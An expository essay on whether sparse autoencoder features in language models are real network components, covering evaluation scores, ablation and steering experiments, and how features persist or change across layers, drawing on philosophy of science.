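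However, a limit of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. Training can move a direction to that limit and give it a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A dictionary that stays close to its random starting point can therefore still carry a lot of information about the network. The results are better evidence of a weakness in matching latents by similarity than of randomness in the dictionaries. If two such SAEs with different seeds each learned the same direction to a similarity of 0.6, their latents would have a similarity of only about 0.36 and would count as unrelated.

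Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. The fully random versions support that criticism. Random directions can achieve an editing score of 0.60, so that score doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's own units.

### Which scores still count as evidence

Explained variance fails most clearly as evidence for individual features, since it was the same for SAEs that recovered 7% of the features as for SAEs that recovered 43%. A low value still counts against a dictionary. Description scores show what a latent responds to, but they are not evidence that the network has learned anything.

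These scores are also the easiest to measure precisely. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and applied 34 measures of quality. Only seven distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. Researchers who choose between designs using the scores that best distinguish them will therefore tend to select for reconstruction, which is weak evidence of recovery.

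Chanin could not check description and causal-editing scores against planted features, because artificial features have no meaning in words and there is no language model to edit. A probing test with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure in the audit. Korznikov and colleagues used an older version with five datasets in their comparison with random dictionaries, so the larger test still needs that comparison.

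Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds holds up better. It largely disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, and in Choi and colleagues' data with planted features, it usually accompanied recovery of the true directions. It also detects problems that other scores miss. Ghosh and colleagues found that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to one trained on 500 million in reconstruction and several functional tests, although hardly any of their latents strictly matched. But real features that share a subspace can have low agreement, and agreement can also be high for compound features that every SAE tends to learn.

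The entropy measure is promising because random networks don't score well on it, just as they don't on agreement between seeds. For any other score, the informative number is its margin over a random network or a random dictionary. In Korznikov and colleagues' probing tests, that margin never exceeded 0.07.

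## Intervening on features

An accurate detector can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers change a feature and see what happens to the network's output.

### Using things to affect other things

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983) that experiments give the strongest grounds for believing in things nobody can observe, because experimenters use them as tools. Physicists measured the mass and charge of electrons almost as soon as they had discovered them, and later built devices that use electrons to affect other parts of nature. By then, Hacking thought, the electron was no longer hypothetical. His best-known line, "if you can spray them, then they are real", came from an experiment that Gelfert recounts in *Manipulative success and the unreal* (2003). Physicists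 at Stanford University were looking for fractional electric charges, and they adjusted the charge on a metal sphere by spraying it with electrons and positrons.

The argument from intervention is different from the argument from agreement between detectors, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* notes that Hacking used both. Intervention can add evidence even when there is only one instrument. In *Microscopes*, Hacking describes injecting fluid into one part of a cell while watching the needle go in, which strengthens the belief that the part is where the image shows it. In a neural network, intervention can also reveal traces that every detector finds but no later layer uses, because changing them would not change the output.

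Hacking's standard requires more than manipulating an entity. In a passage that Sidzińska quotes in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, he says that physicists rely on a few well-established facts about electrons to build an apparatus for studying something else. He denies that they build the instrument first and then infer from its success that electrons exist. By this standard, a researcher who turns up a "coffee" latent to see whether the network writes about coffee is still testing a hypothesis about the latent. The latent becomes a tool when the researcher relies on it to learn something else about the network.

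Gelfert objects that people can manipulate things that don't exist. When an electron is missing from its usual place in a semiconductor, the gap behaves like a positively charged particle. The inventors of the transistor found that they were injecting these "holes" into their device and could use them to amplify a current. But on Gelfert's account, electrons are the only particles moving through the material, and a hole is a collective effect of a great many of them. Sidzińska defends Hacking by arguing that people can use something successfully without a precise theory of what it is. Both points apply to SAEs, because someone who steers a network with a latent has certainly affected something but may be wrong about what the unit is. Gelfert cites Richard Reiner and Robert Pierson's similar worry that a successful manipulation doesn't show that exactly one kind of thing was responsible, "rather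 than two kinds or a thousand kinds".

### Ablation and steering

To ablate a latent, researchers run the network on a text and record the probability of the next token. They run it again, and at the layer where they trained the SAE they subtract the latent's contribution from the activation. The later layers then continue from the altered activation, and the researchers compare the new probability with the old one. To steer, they add the latent's direction to the activation, usually at every token, and read the text that the network generates. If $h$ is the activation, $z_i$ the latent's value and $d_i$ its decoder direction, the two changes are

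$$h_{\text{ablated}}=h-z_i d_i,\qquad h_{\text{steered}}=h+\alpha d_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the dose. A third version, called clamping, sets the latent to a chosen value $c$ by adding $(c-z_i)d_i$. Ablation is clamping with $c=0$.

Ablation is only possible where the latent is active, so it tests what the latent contributes to the model's output on a particular text. Steering also works where the latent is off. It tests what the direction can do, which may be more than it ordinarily does.

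Ablating thousands of latents one at a time takes thousands of runs. Researchers therefore often estimate all the effects at once from the gradient of the output, a method called attribution:

$$\text{effect of latent } i\approx z_i\,(d_i\cdot\nabla_h m),$$

where $m$ is the output measure, such as the log probability of the next token. The estimate misses nonlinear effects. Even so, in Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet it correlated with the true effects of ablation much better than the latents' activation values did. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, draw attention to this result, which Anthropic reported in a footnote. It means that how strongly a latent fires is a poor guide to how much it matters, even though researchers usually label latents by what makes them fire.

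Steering and ablation also support different conclusions. If steering with a latent produces refusals, the direction is sufficient to cause refusal under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues note that this doesn't make it necessary, because the network may have other routes to the same behavior. If ablating a latent changes nothing, the network may not use it, or another component may have compensated for its loss.

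### The Golden Gate Bridge

In the most famous demonstration, published in 2024 in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When they clamped it to ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. When they clamped a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, the model's advice on getting to a grocery store down the street changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

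An arbitrary direction seems very unlikely to have produced either answer. But both interventions used activations far outside the normal range, so they don't meet Craver's requirement that a component have its effects when the system works normally. Later layers may respond differently to the much weaker "bridge" activation in an ordinary sentence about San Francisco.

### Causal graphs

Anthropic's researchers have since used latents in a way that is closer to Hacking's idea of a tool. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew graphs of how latents affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent helps predict the outputs of its own layer and later ones. Each graph describes a single prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, and each arrow's weight is how much one latent directly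 contributes to another's value, with the attention patterns held fixed.

When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, and from there to "Austin". The researchers relied on these latents to learn that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step. To check this, they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Ronge and colleagues complain that a similar example from 2024, about the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, showed only that the relevant latents were active, not how they interacted. The Dallas experiment partly answers that complaint.

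Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanism. The researchers judged for themselves when they had learned something, so the quarter doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior the graphs explain.

### Coffee and coffins

Anthropic has not published the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet, so nobody outside the company can repeat the original experiments. Ronge and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to test the same two claims, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that these features can steer a model. Their SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public set with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers, and the language model o4-mini wrote the feature labels.

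The basic results held. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, and the latent's average and maximum activation both rose with each level. Positive steering made the model name coffee as its favorite drink, and negative steering removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. Steering also worked with more abstract latents. One for hypothetical statements filled an explanation of photosynthesis with "would have", and one for lists turned the same explanation into a list.

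Other latents were less well behaved, as these examples of steering show. Negative doses suppress a latent's direction.

| Label of the latent | Dose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms (layer 18) | 2 | Favorite drink changes from a margarita to coffee |
| Regret, mourning and sadness | 10 | "The best thing that ever happened to me" becomes a sad story |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | −10 | The word "exposure" disappears from a text about camera settings |
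| References to coffee (layer 29) | −20 | "Coffin" disappears from a funeral, and "casket" appears |
| Tennis and related terms | 1 | Favorite sport changes from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis and related terms | 2 | Favorite sport becomes tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | Favorite drink becomes coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 and 8 | Favorite drink becomes hot tea, with coffee mentioned later |
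| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | Example of a bird changes from a hummingbird to an American robin |

Steering generally worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.

The labels were also poor at telling latents apart. Five latents in layer 18 had labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and measured how strongly all five latents fired on every phrase. The matching latent was the most active for only two of the five sets of phrases. A latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" didn't fire on the word "coffee" alone, but did fire on "cup of poison". Three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but fired on different words and had different effects. One latent labeled as being about climate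 change fired on almost 97% of tokens.

Ronge and colleagues conclude that SAE steering is too fragile for safety-critical uses, and that researchers should focus less on what a feature represents and more on predicting the effects of changing it. They compare this to drug approval, which requires evidence about patients' outcomes but not a complete account of how the drug works. However, the steering failures they report have different implications for whether features are real.

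The coffin latent is the best example of a latent whose activations and steering effects agree even though its label is wrong. It fires on the letters "coff", and suppressing it removes words that contain them. Similarly, a "Morocco" latent fired on words containing "mor", such as "morsel", and steering it influenced such words. Ronge and colleagues count these cases against interpretability, since the aim was to find human concepts rather than strings of letters. But these cases are fairly encouraging as evidence about the network, because two different tests point to the same string for each latent.

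The tennis result is harder to assess. Ronge and colleagues generated text with some randomness but a fixed seed, so the table shows only one passage for each dose. A small change in the probabilities can change the first word, which then affects the rest of the passage. At a dose of 1, the tennis direction could have raised the probability of "tennis" substantially without that word being sampled. The probabilities of "baseball", "soccer" and "tennis" at each dose would have been more informative than the text.

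Some of the fragility may also come from how doses were measured. Anthropic expressed its doses as multiples of a latent's normal maximum. Judging by their listed settings, Ronge and colleagues multiplied the latent's direction directly by their coefficient, so a dose of 10 could be huge for one latent and modest for another. They also observed that coffee latents reach higher values in deeper layers, so a fixed dose is smaller there relative to the latent's usual range. This could partly explain why late layers seemed so hard to steer.

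Ronge and colleagues looked for instructive examples and don't estimate how common each kind of failure is. Jedryszek and Crook sampled latents at random, though from a much smaller model, Pythia-70M. They steered with 300 latents from an ordinary TopK SAE on three prompts each, and GPT-5.1 judged that the text moved toward the concept in the latent's label in only 6.3% of cases. For an SAE trained with a penalty on large weights, the figure was 13.0%, but this excludes 115 of the 300 latents that had no valid label. Counting those as failures lowers it to 8%. The quality of a latent's label hardly predicted whether steering worked, with a correlation of 0.06 for the ordinary SAE and 0.14 for the other. They steered with every latent at the same strength, so some may have failed only because that strength didn't suit them.

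### Comparison with simpler methods

Successful steering would be stronger evidence for SAEs if they steered better than methods that aren't designed to find a network's parts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model write about a given concept while still following an unrelated instruction in fluent text. A language model graded the results, and the combined score ranged from 0 to 2.

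Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average, compared with 0.24 for steering with the difference in means and 0.17 for steering with SAE latents. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. The concepts came from the labels of the SAE's own latents, which should have favored the SAEs, but the other methods had the advantage of examples of each concept.

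Part of the trouble was the choice of latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish latents that track patterns in the input from latents that have a clear effect on the output, and find that few do both well. A latent chosen by a label that describes what makes it fire is therefore often useless for steering. Discarding latents with weak effects on the output improved SAE steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods that learn from labeled examples.

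*AxBench* is good evidence about which tool to use, but weaker evidence about what is in the network. Prompting did best by a wide margin, and a prompt isn't a component of the network. A feature can also be part of the mechanism without being a good way to control the network's output. The division that Arad and colleagues found is more relevant to mechanism. A latent that tracks the input but has little effect on the output may not be part of the mechanism, though it could still matter to intermediate steps.

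### Controls for steering

Adding any sufficiently large vector to an activation will change the output, so a change alone doesn't prove that a feature is part of the mechanism. The simplest control is to add a random vector of the same length. Without this control, it is hard to tell how much of Jedryszek and Crook's 6.3% success rate is due to the latents, since a judge comparing pairs of passages will sometimes see a shift toward a concept by chance. The same problem applies to the switch from baseball to soccer.

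But a random direction is a weak baseline. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it barely overlaps with any particular feature and lies mostly along directions in which the network's activations vary little. If a latent's direction outperforms it, that direction is special in some way, but perhaps only because real activations vary along it. A better baseline is a direction built from real activations, such as the difference between the activations on two unrelated texts, or the direction of another latent with a similar label.

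Specificity should be tested separately, by measuring the intervention's effect on related concepts as well as the target. If turning up "tennis" raises the probability of every sport, the direction contains a good deal of "sport", and calling it a tennis feature is misleading. Ronge and colleagues' pigeon latent would fail this test because it produced robins at every intervention strength.

The dose should also stay within the range of values that the latent takes on ordinary text. Within that range, the effect should change smoothly with the dose, and at small doses, halving the dose should roughly halve the effect on the log probability. An effect that appears only just before the text becomes incoherent is more likely to come from pushing the network outside its training conditions. The dose is less of a problem for ablation, because zero is the most common value of any sparse latent.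 However, turning off the coffee latent in a passage about espresso may still produce a combination of activations that the later layers never received in training.

### The part that SAEs leave out

An SAE never reconstructs an activation completely. The activation is the sum of the reconstruction and a remainder,

$$h=\hat h+e,$$

and researchers have to decide what to do with $e$ when they intervene. Templeton and colleagues kept it, so that the model behaved normally until they changed a latent. This was a sensible choice, since their SAEs explained only about 65% of the variance or a little more.

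Leaving out an SAE's reconstruction error can make a model much worse at predicting text. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

Researchers often report the increase in loss from using an SAE's reconstruction as the share of loss recovered compared with setting the whole activation to zero, which makes the increase look smaller. Suppose a model's normal loss is 3.0, its loss with the activation zeroed is 10.0, and its loss with the reconstruction is 3.2. The SAE has recovered 6.8 of the 7.0 points, or 97%. The increase of 0.2 is more informative, because zeroing a layer's activation damages the model's performance so badly that even a very poor reconstruction would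 recover a large share of the loss.

Keeping the remainder also has a drawback, because it may contain part of the feature. An L1 penalty makes latents' values slightly too low, so subtracting a latent's contribution leaves a little of the feature in the activation. Absorption leaves more of the feature behind, because if a "starts with S" latent is already off on "short", researchers can't remove the feature there by switching that latent off. A weak effect from ablation is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use the feature.

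The remainder may also contain structure that the network uses. Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changed its predictions much more than random errors of the same size did, which suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something important. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that the difference was no longer abnormally large when they used random errors that better matched the statistics of real activations. Much of the original difference therefore came from comparing SAE errors with unrealistic random errors.

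Causal graphs have the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues included nodes for their transcoder's errors, and an arrow from one of these nodes represents an unidentified influence on the output. If most of the influence on an answer passes through error nodes, the labeled latents can't be the whole explanation, even when intervening on them has the expected effect.

### From a direction to a unit

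Retraining, changing the dictionary size and comparing networks all depend on how activations are distributed, so they share any error this causes. Intervention depends on what later layers do with an activation, and an ordinary SAE's training doesn't use that information. A latent that passes both kinds of test therefore has better support than one that has only recurred in another fifty SAEs. Results from the two kinds of test can also be related, as when Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable latents did more harm than switching off unstable ones.

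Interventions provide much stronger evidence that a direction matters than that it is the network's own unit. Suppose a later layer responds to a direction $f$, and a researcher steers with a latent whose direction $d$ has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with $f$. Steering with strength $\alpha$ along $d$ adds only $0.7\alpha$ along $f$. Raising the strength by 43% adds the full $\alpha$ along $f$, but it also adds a component of about the same size in a perpendicular direction. If nothing the researcher measures depends on that perpendicular direction, $d$ will appear to work exactly as well as $f$.

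Joshi and colleagues argue that identifying the right subspace may be enough for steering, because any direction with a large component in it will work, whereas editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires identifying the individual elements. Successful steering is therefore compatible with every dictionary that spans the same subspace, even dictionaries that have no latents in common. Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. A common example was calling a set of components that affects a behavior "the" circuit.

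A more discriminating experiment would vary the steering vector's direction as well as its length. If a later layer responds to the activation's component along $f$, adding a vector of fixed length has the greatest effect when the vector points along $f$, and the effect falls off with the cosine of the angle. A researcher could rotate the steering vector from a latent's direction toward its neighbors, within the subspace they share, and find where the effect is largest. If the effect peaks at the latent's own direction for many different outputs, that is good evidence that the direction functions as a unit in the network. If the peak is at a different direction in the same plane for each output, as might happen with the days of the week, the plane is a better candidate for the unit.

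## Features without a location

Wimsatt's everyday example of a robust object is a table, whose edges we see and feel in the same place. Scientists often identify the parts of a mechanism by location too. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two strategies for discovering mechanisms. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler operations, and localization assigns each operation to a component with a definite place in the system. Kästner and Crook recommend both for neural networks. SAE features make localization difficult because a feature is a direction spread over many neurons that also carry other features, and a very similar feature often appears at several layers.

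### Neurons and layers

The spread over neurons matters less than it seems, at least in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Suppose someone rotates every activation $x$ in the stream by a matrix $R$ and adjusts each weight matrix $W$ that reads from it to compensate. The result is the same:

$$(WR^\top)(Rx)=Wx.$$

A feature that lay along a single axis, $(1,0)$, may now lie along $(0.71,\,0.71)$. It has gone from one neuron to two, but the network computes what it did before, apart from small effects of normalization in some models. So there is no fixed answer to which neurons in the residual stream hold a feature. (Neurons inside a feedforward layer are different, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.)

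Which layers hold a feature is a better question. If $g_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ computes, the stream changes by

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+g_\ell(x_\ell),$$

so whatever one layer writes along a direction stays there until a later layer cancels it. One would therefore expect most features to be present at many layers.

### One dictionary for all layers

To test this, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on the residual stream at every layer of a model, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example (*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*). They did this for five Pythia models and three others, including GPT-2. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on at later ones.

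In Pythia-70m, the shared SAE left 7% of the first layer's variance and 14% of the fifth layer's unexplained, almost exactly as much as SAEs trained on each of those layers alone. An SAE trained only on the first layer also left 7% of that layer's variance unexplained, but 68% of the fifth layer's.

But the latents didn't stay on as expected. Lawson and colleagues treated the layer $L$ at which a latent fires as a random quantity, weighted by how strongly the latent fires there, and calculated two ratios:

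$$\frac{\mathbb E[\operatorname{Var}(L\mid J)]}{\operatorname{Var}(L)},\qquad \frac{\mathbb E[\operatorname{Var}(L\mid J,T)]}{\mathbb E[\operatorname{Var}(L\mid J)]}.$$

Here $J$ is the latent and $T$ the token. The first ratio measures how widely a typical latent ranges over the layers when all tokens are taken together. It was between 54% and 88%, so latents range widely. The second measures how much of that range remains on a single token, and it was only about 1% to 10%. A latent might fire at layer 2 on one token and layer 10 on another, but it seldom fires at all the layers from 2 to 10 on the same token.

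Lawson and colleagues conclude that for a given prompt most latents are active at a single layer. Their maps of individual prompts support this, but the percentages alone don't. A latent that is equally active at $n$ adjacent layers has a variance of $(n^2-1)/12$. In a 24-layer model that uses its layers evenly, with ratios of 80% and 5%, for example, the average variance on a single token would be about 1.9, close to the 2 that five adjacent layers would give. The averages are therefore compatible with a fair number of latents being active over a few adjacent layers.

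One worry is that the SAE learned a separate copy of the same latent for each layer. Lawson and colleagues checked this by building an artificial dictionary of random directions, each copied once per layer with some noise. Pairs of copies had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and the real dictionary had very few pairs that similar. The check would miss copies that were less similar than this, which could exist if the network represents the same thing along different directions in different layers.

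Before training, the researchers also tried converting each layer's activations into a format closer to the last layer's, using a method called the tuned lens. They expected this to make latents active at more layers. It did so modestly on single tokens, but over all tokens the first ratio fell to about 40%. Differences in format between layers are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

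### Following a latent through the layers

Most researchers train a separate SAE for each layer and then look for latents that correspond. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, with 24,576 latents at each of 12 layers. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and measured the correlation between the activations of every pair of latents in adjacent layers. If a latent had a correlation of at least 0.95 with one in the next layer, they counted the feature as passed through.

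One latent for the word "panic" persisted through six consecutive layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But at each layer more than half of the latents had no such successor, and in the later layers about 80% had none. Some of the new latents looked like combinations of earlier ones. For example, a latent for Estonia fired almost only when two latents in the previous layer both fired, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Other latents became narrower with depth. One responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a latent in a later layer responded only to evidence in court.

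Balcells and colleagues tested whether a feature seems to vanish because the next layer's SAE failed to learn it. Such a feature should appear in that SAE's reconstruction error, but they found no sign of it there along the old latent's direction. They suggest that such features may have split or merged.

A more basic problem is that the study has no baseline from comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer. When Lim and colleagues retrained SAEs on one layer of Pythia-70m, the median correlation between stable latents and their matches was 0.90, so more than half of even the stable latents would have failed a 0.95 test without any change of layer. GPT-2 and its SAEs may behave differently, but until someone makes that comparison, we can't tell how many features "disappear" because the layer changed and how many because any two SAEs ordinarily disagree.

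Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, got a rather different result for Gemma-2-2B. They matched latents without running any text through the model, by finding the one-to-one pairing that minimized the squared differences between the SAEs' weights. Because activation vectors get longer in deeper layers, they first rescaled each latent's weights by its firing threshold. A language model then compared the automatic descriptions of matched latents and rated them as the same, possibly the same or different. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually and remained significant for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning.

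Features seem to last longer in Gemma's later layers, while GPT-2 loses the most features in its later layers. The two studies used different models and different tests, and both tests have faults. In the Gemma study, the number of latents the early SAEs used per token varied from 59 to 141 across the first five layers, and Balagansky and colleagues attribute most of the poor matching there to this variation. The Gemma SAEs also shared a random seed, which may have helped some of the matches. Descriptions don't reliably show whether two latents are the same. The six "panic" latents in GPT-2 had six different descriptions, including "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis".

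Balagansky and colleagues also test the pairs by skipping a layer. They take the latents at one layer, relabel them as their partners in the next, and use the next layer's decoder to produce the activation. From layer 10 on, this did little damage to the model's predictions. However, using the earlier layer's own reconstruction in place of the next layer's activation worked at least as well. The test is therefore good evidence that neighboring layers have similar activations, but not that the pairs are right.

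### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it in what they described as a preliminary note. It reads the activations of several layers at once, computes one set of latent values, and uses them to reconstruct every layer:

$$z=\mathcal S\Big(\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell E_\ell^\top x_\ell+b\Big)\Big),\qquad \hat x_\ell=D_\ell z+b_\ell.$$

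$E_\ell$ and $D_\ell$ are the encoder and decoder for layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal S$ keeps only the largest values. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer, so a feature can change direction between layers and still be one latent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this simplifies causal graphs, because a feature no longer appears once per layer.

Researchers had observed that crosscoder latents have decoder directions of similar length at every layer, which makes them look like features of the whole network. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, questioned this. They trained crosscoders on eight layers of four models and measured each latent's spread as

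$$\frac{\sum_\ell a_\ell}{\max_\ell a_\ell},$$

which is 1 if everything depends on one layer and 8 if all eight count equally. When $a_\ell$ was the length of the decoder direction at layer $\ell$, the average was above 7. When $a_\ell$ was the change in the latent's value after they blanked out layer $\ell$'s input, it was only about 2.

Demou and colleagues consider this a failure of the crosscoder, but it may also happen when the network merely carries a signal forward. Suppose the network writes a feature at one layer and copies it unchanged through the other seven. A latent can then read the feature at any single layer and still reconstruct it at all eight, and nothing in the training discourages this. Its spread would be 8 by the first measure and 1 by the second. This explanation fits the finding that the latents that depended on few layers mostly detected things like digits and punctuation,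 which are present in the input from the start.

To address this, Demou and colleagues hid some layers at random during training while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct them. They also made latents share a limited set of patterns across layers. The second metric roughly doubled, and more latents responded to concepts such as US states. The doubling is weak evidence about the network, because the training penalized latents that read from one layer. Reconstruction error also fell by 25–50%, which is stronger evidence.

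The four studies define "the same feature at another layer" in four ways, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

| Study | What counts as the same feature | How far it extends |
|---|---|---|
| Lawson and colleagues | One latent of an SAE shared by all layers | Many layers over all tokens, usually few on any one token |
| Balcells and colleagues | Latents in adjacent layers with activations correlated at 0.95 or more | Fewer than half survive one step |
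| Balagansky and colleagues | Latents paired by their weights, with similar descriptions | About five layers, from layer 10 on |
| Demou and colleagues | One latent of a crosscoder | Decoder spread over nearly all of eight layers, value dependent on about two |

### One part, five parts or a signal

If latents at five successive layers fire on the same tokens, they could be five readings of a single signal, five separate parts if each layer recomputes the same property, or one part that several layers build together. In a similar case, neuroscientists count an impulse recorded at five points along a nerve fiber as one signal, even though the fiber's membrane regenerates it along the way.

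Interventions, unlike correlations, could show how the feature comes to appear in all five layers. If the network only carries the signal forward, removing it at the first of the five layers should remove it from the other four. If each layer recomputes it, the later latents should recover. If the layers build it together, blocking any one layer's contribution should weaken the feature in all the layers after it.

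Balcells and colleagues did part of this experiment. They switched off latents in one layer and measured the change in latents in the next. On average, the effect was larger for pairs of latents that correlated more strongly, but the relationship was weak. It should have been strong if every highly correlated pair were the same signal passed from one layer to the next. They point out that another latent in the earlier layer may keep the later one active, so a small effect doesn't prove that the later layer recomputed anything. They also followed the effect for only one layer.

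The answer affects how strong the evidence from agreement between layers is. If the five latents are readings of one signal, they are hardly independent, since each SAE was trained on nearly the same activations as the one before. A latent that recurs at five layers then has about as much support as one that recurs in five SAEs trained on a single layer. If the five layers each compute the property separately, the agreement indicates that the property is important enough for the network to compute repeatedly.

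### The dormitory groups

Wimsatt thought a thing could be robust without having edges that anyone can see or touch. He wrote that there is "nothing sacred about using perceptual criteria" to tell things apart, and that any scientific detection procedure will do. His example was a 1971 study by the psychologist Martha McClintock of 135 women living in college dormitories. Their menstrual cycles began out of step, but after some months they had apparently fallen into 17 groups, each with a common rhythm. The members of each group were the women who spent the most time together. A researcher could identify a woman's group from her cycle or her friendships, without knowing where her room was.

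The synchrony has not replicated. In 2006, Zhengwei Yang and Jeffrey Schank reported that they had followed 186 women in Chinese dormitories for more than a year and that the women's cycles did not synchronize. They also re-examined McClintock's study and concluded that its synchrony was no greater than chance would produce. Cycles of different lengths drift in and out of step, so some friends' cycles will converge for a while even if they don't influence each other.

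This undermines the example but does not refute the principle. Friendships still mark out groups, but no second boundary coincides with the first, so the groups are not robust in the way Wimsatt believed. Anyone who matches latents across layers without a chance baseline risks making the same mistake.

Wimsatt also describes what he calls a functional localization fallacy, in which people attribute to an object with clear boundaries, such as a gene or a neuron, something that belongs to a larger system. SAE researchers risk this error because they have to choose a layer before they start. A "layer 18 coffee feature" is labeled that way because the researcher trained the SAE at layer 18, but the network may have formed the feature at layer 9 and may use it at layer 25.

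### Parts without places

Philosophers disagree about whether a component of a mechanism needs a location. Daniel Weiskopf argued in 2011 that psychological models can be good explanations even when their components don't correspond to separate parts of the brain with their own locations. A component might be spread through the same tissue as several others and still have its own role. In the same year, Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that a functional explanation is only a sketch of a mechanism, and is complete once someone fills in the structures that perform the functions.

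Mechanists have since relaxed their idea of a structure. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, quotes Craver and two coauthors as allowing that a mechanism's components may be distributed and may lack the boundaries people expect of objects. Michael Silberstein objects to this move. He argues that the properties of whole brain networks constrain what the brain does in ways that can't be recovered by dividing the brain into located parts. A mechanistic account that requires localization doesn't cover such cases, but one that drops the requirement risks becoming "too broad, non-unique or downright trivial". Lauren Ross, who studied how biologists use the word "mechanism", reports that they associate it with decomposition and localization and have other causal concepts for other systems.

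SAE features have a better claim to be real parts than Weiskopf's psychological components, because researchers can inspect their structure. If a feature is a direction, its structure consists of the weights that write along it and the weights that read from it, and researchers can list them. That should largely satisfy Piccinini and Craver, even though the weights are scattered over many neurons and layers. A feature can also have a role that no other could fill, as ion channels and neurotransmitters do in the release of chemicals between nerve cells. Hochstein contrasts these parts with the molecules of a flowing liquid, which are interchangeable. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas latents with California ones, Claude named a different capital.

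A part's location can also vary. Daniel Burnston has argued that what a brain area does depends on the context. For instance, area MT, long regarded as specialized for visual motion, also responds to depth. On this view, localization is still possible, but a claim about an area's function has to include the conditions under which it holds. Lawson and colleagues' result could mean that claims about a latent's location in a language model need similar conditions, if the latent's layer depends on the token.

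Silberstein's worry about triviality remains serious for features. A layer's activation space contains infinitely many directions, and each has some weights that write along it and some that read from it. If that were enough to make a direction a component, every direction would be one. Just as a table has an edge that separates it from the air, a feature needs something that distinguishes its direction from nearby directions.

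### Edges in activation space

One possible edge is a sharp drop in the effect of steering as a researcher rotates the steering vector away from a latent's direction. If the effect is proportional to the cosine of the angle, it will instead fall gradually, to 94% of its full size at 20 degrees and 71% at 45 degrees.

An edge could appear if the next layer has a threshold. Suppose that a neuron responds only to the part of the signal above 0.7 and that the signal has strength 1. At an angle $\theta$, the response is

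$$\max(0,\ \cos\theta-0.7).$$

It falls to 80% of its maximum at 20 degrees and reaches zero at about 46. This edge moves outward as the signal gets stronger, to about 70 degrees at strength 2, so a researcher would have to measure it at strengths that occur in ordinary text. Lawson and colleagues did not rotate their latents in this way.

They did measure another candidate, the gap between a latent and its nearest neighbor in the dictionary. The average cosine similarity to the nearest neighbor ranged from 0.18 in Pythia-1.4b to 0.28 in Pythia-70m, or angles of roughly 80 to 74 degrees, so almost every latent has a wide empty region around it.

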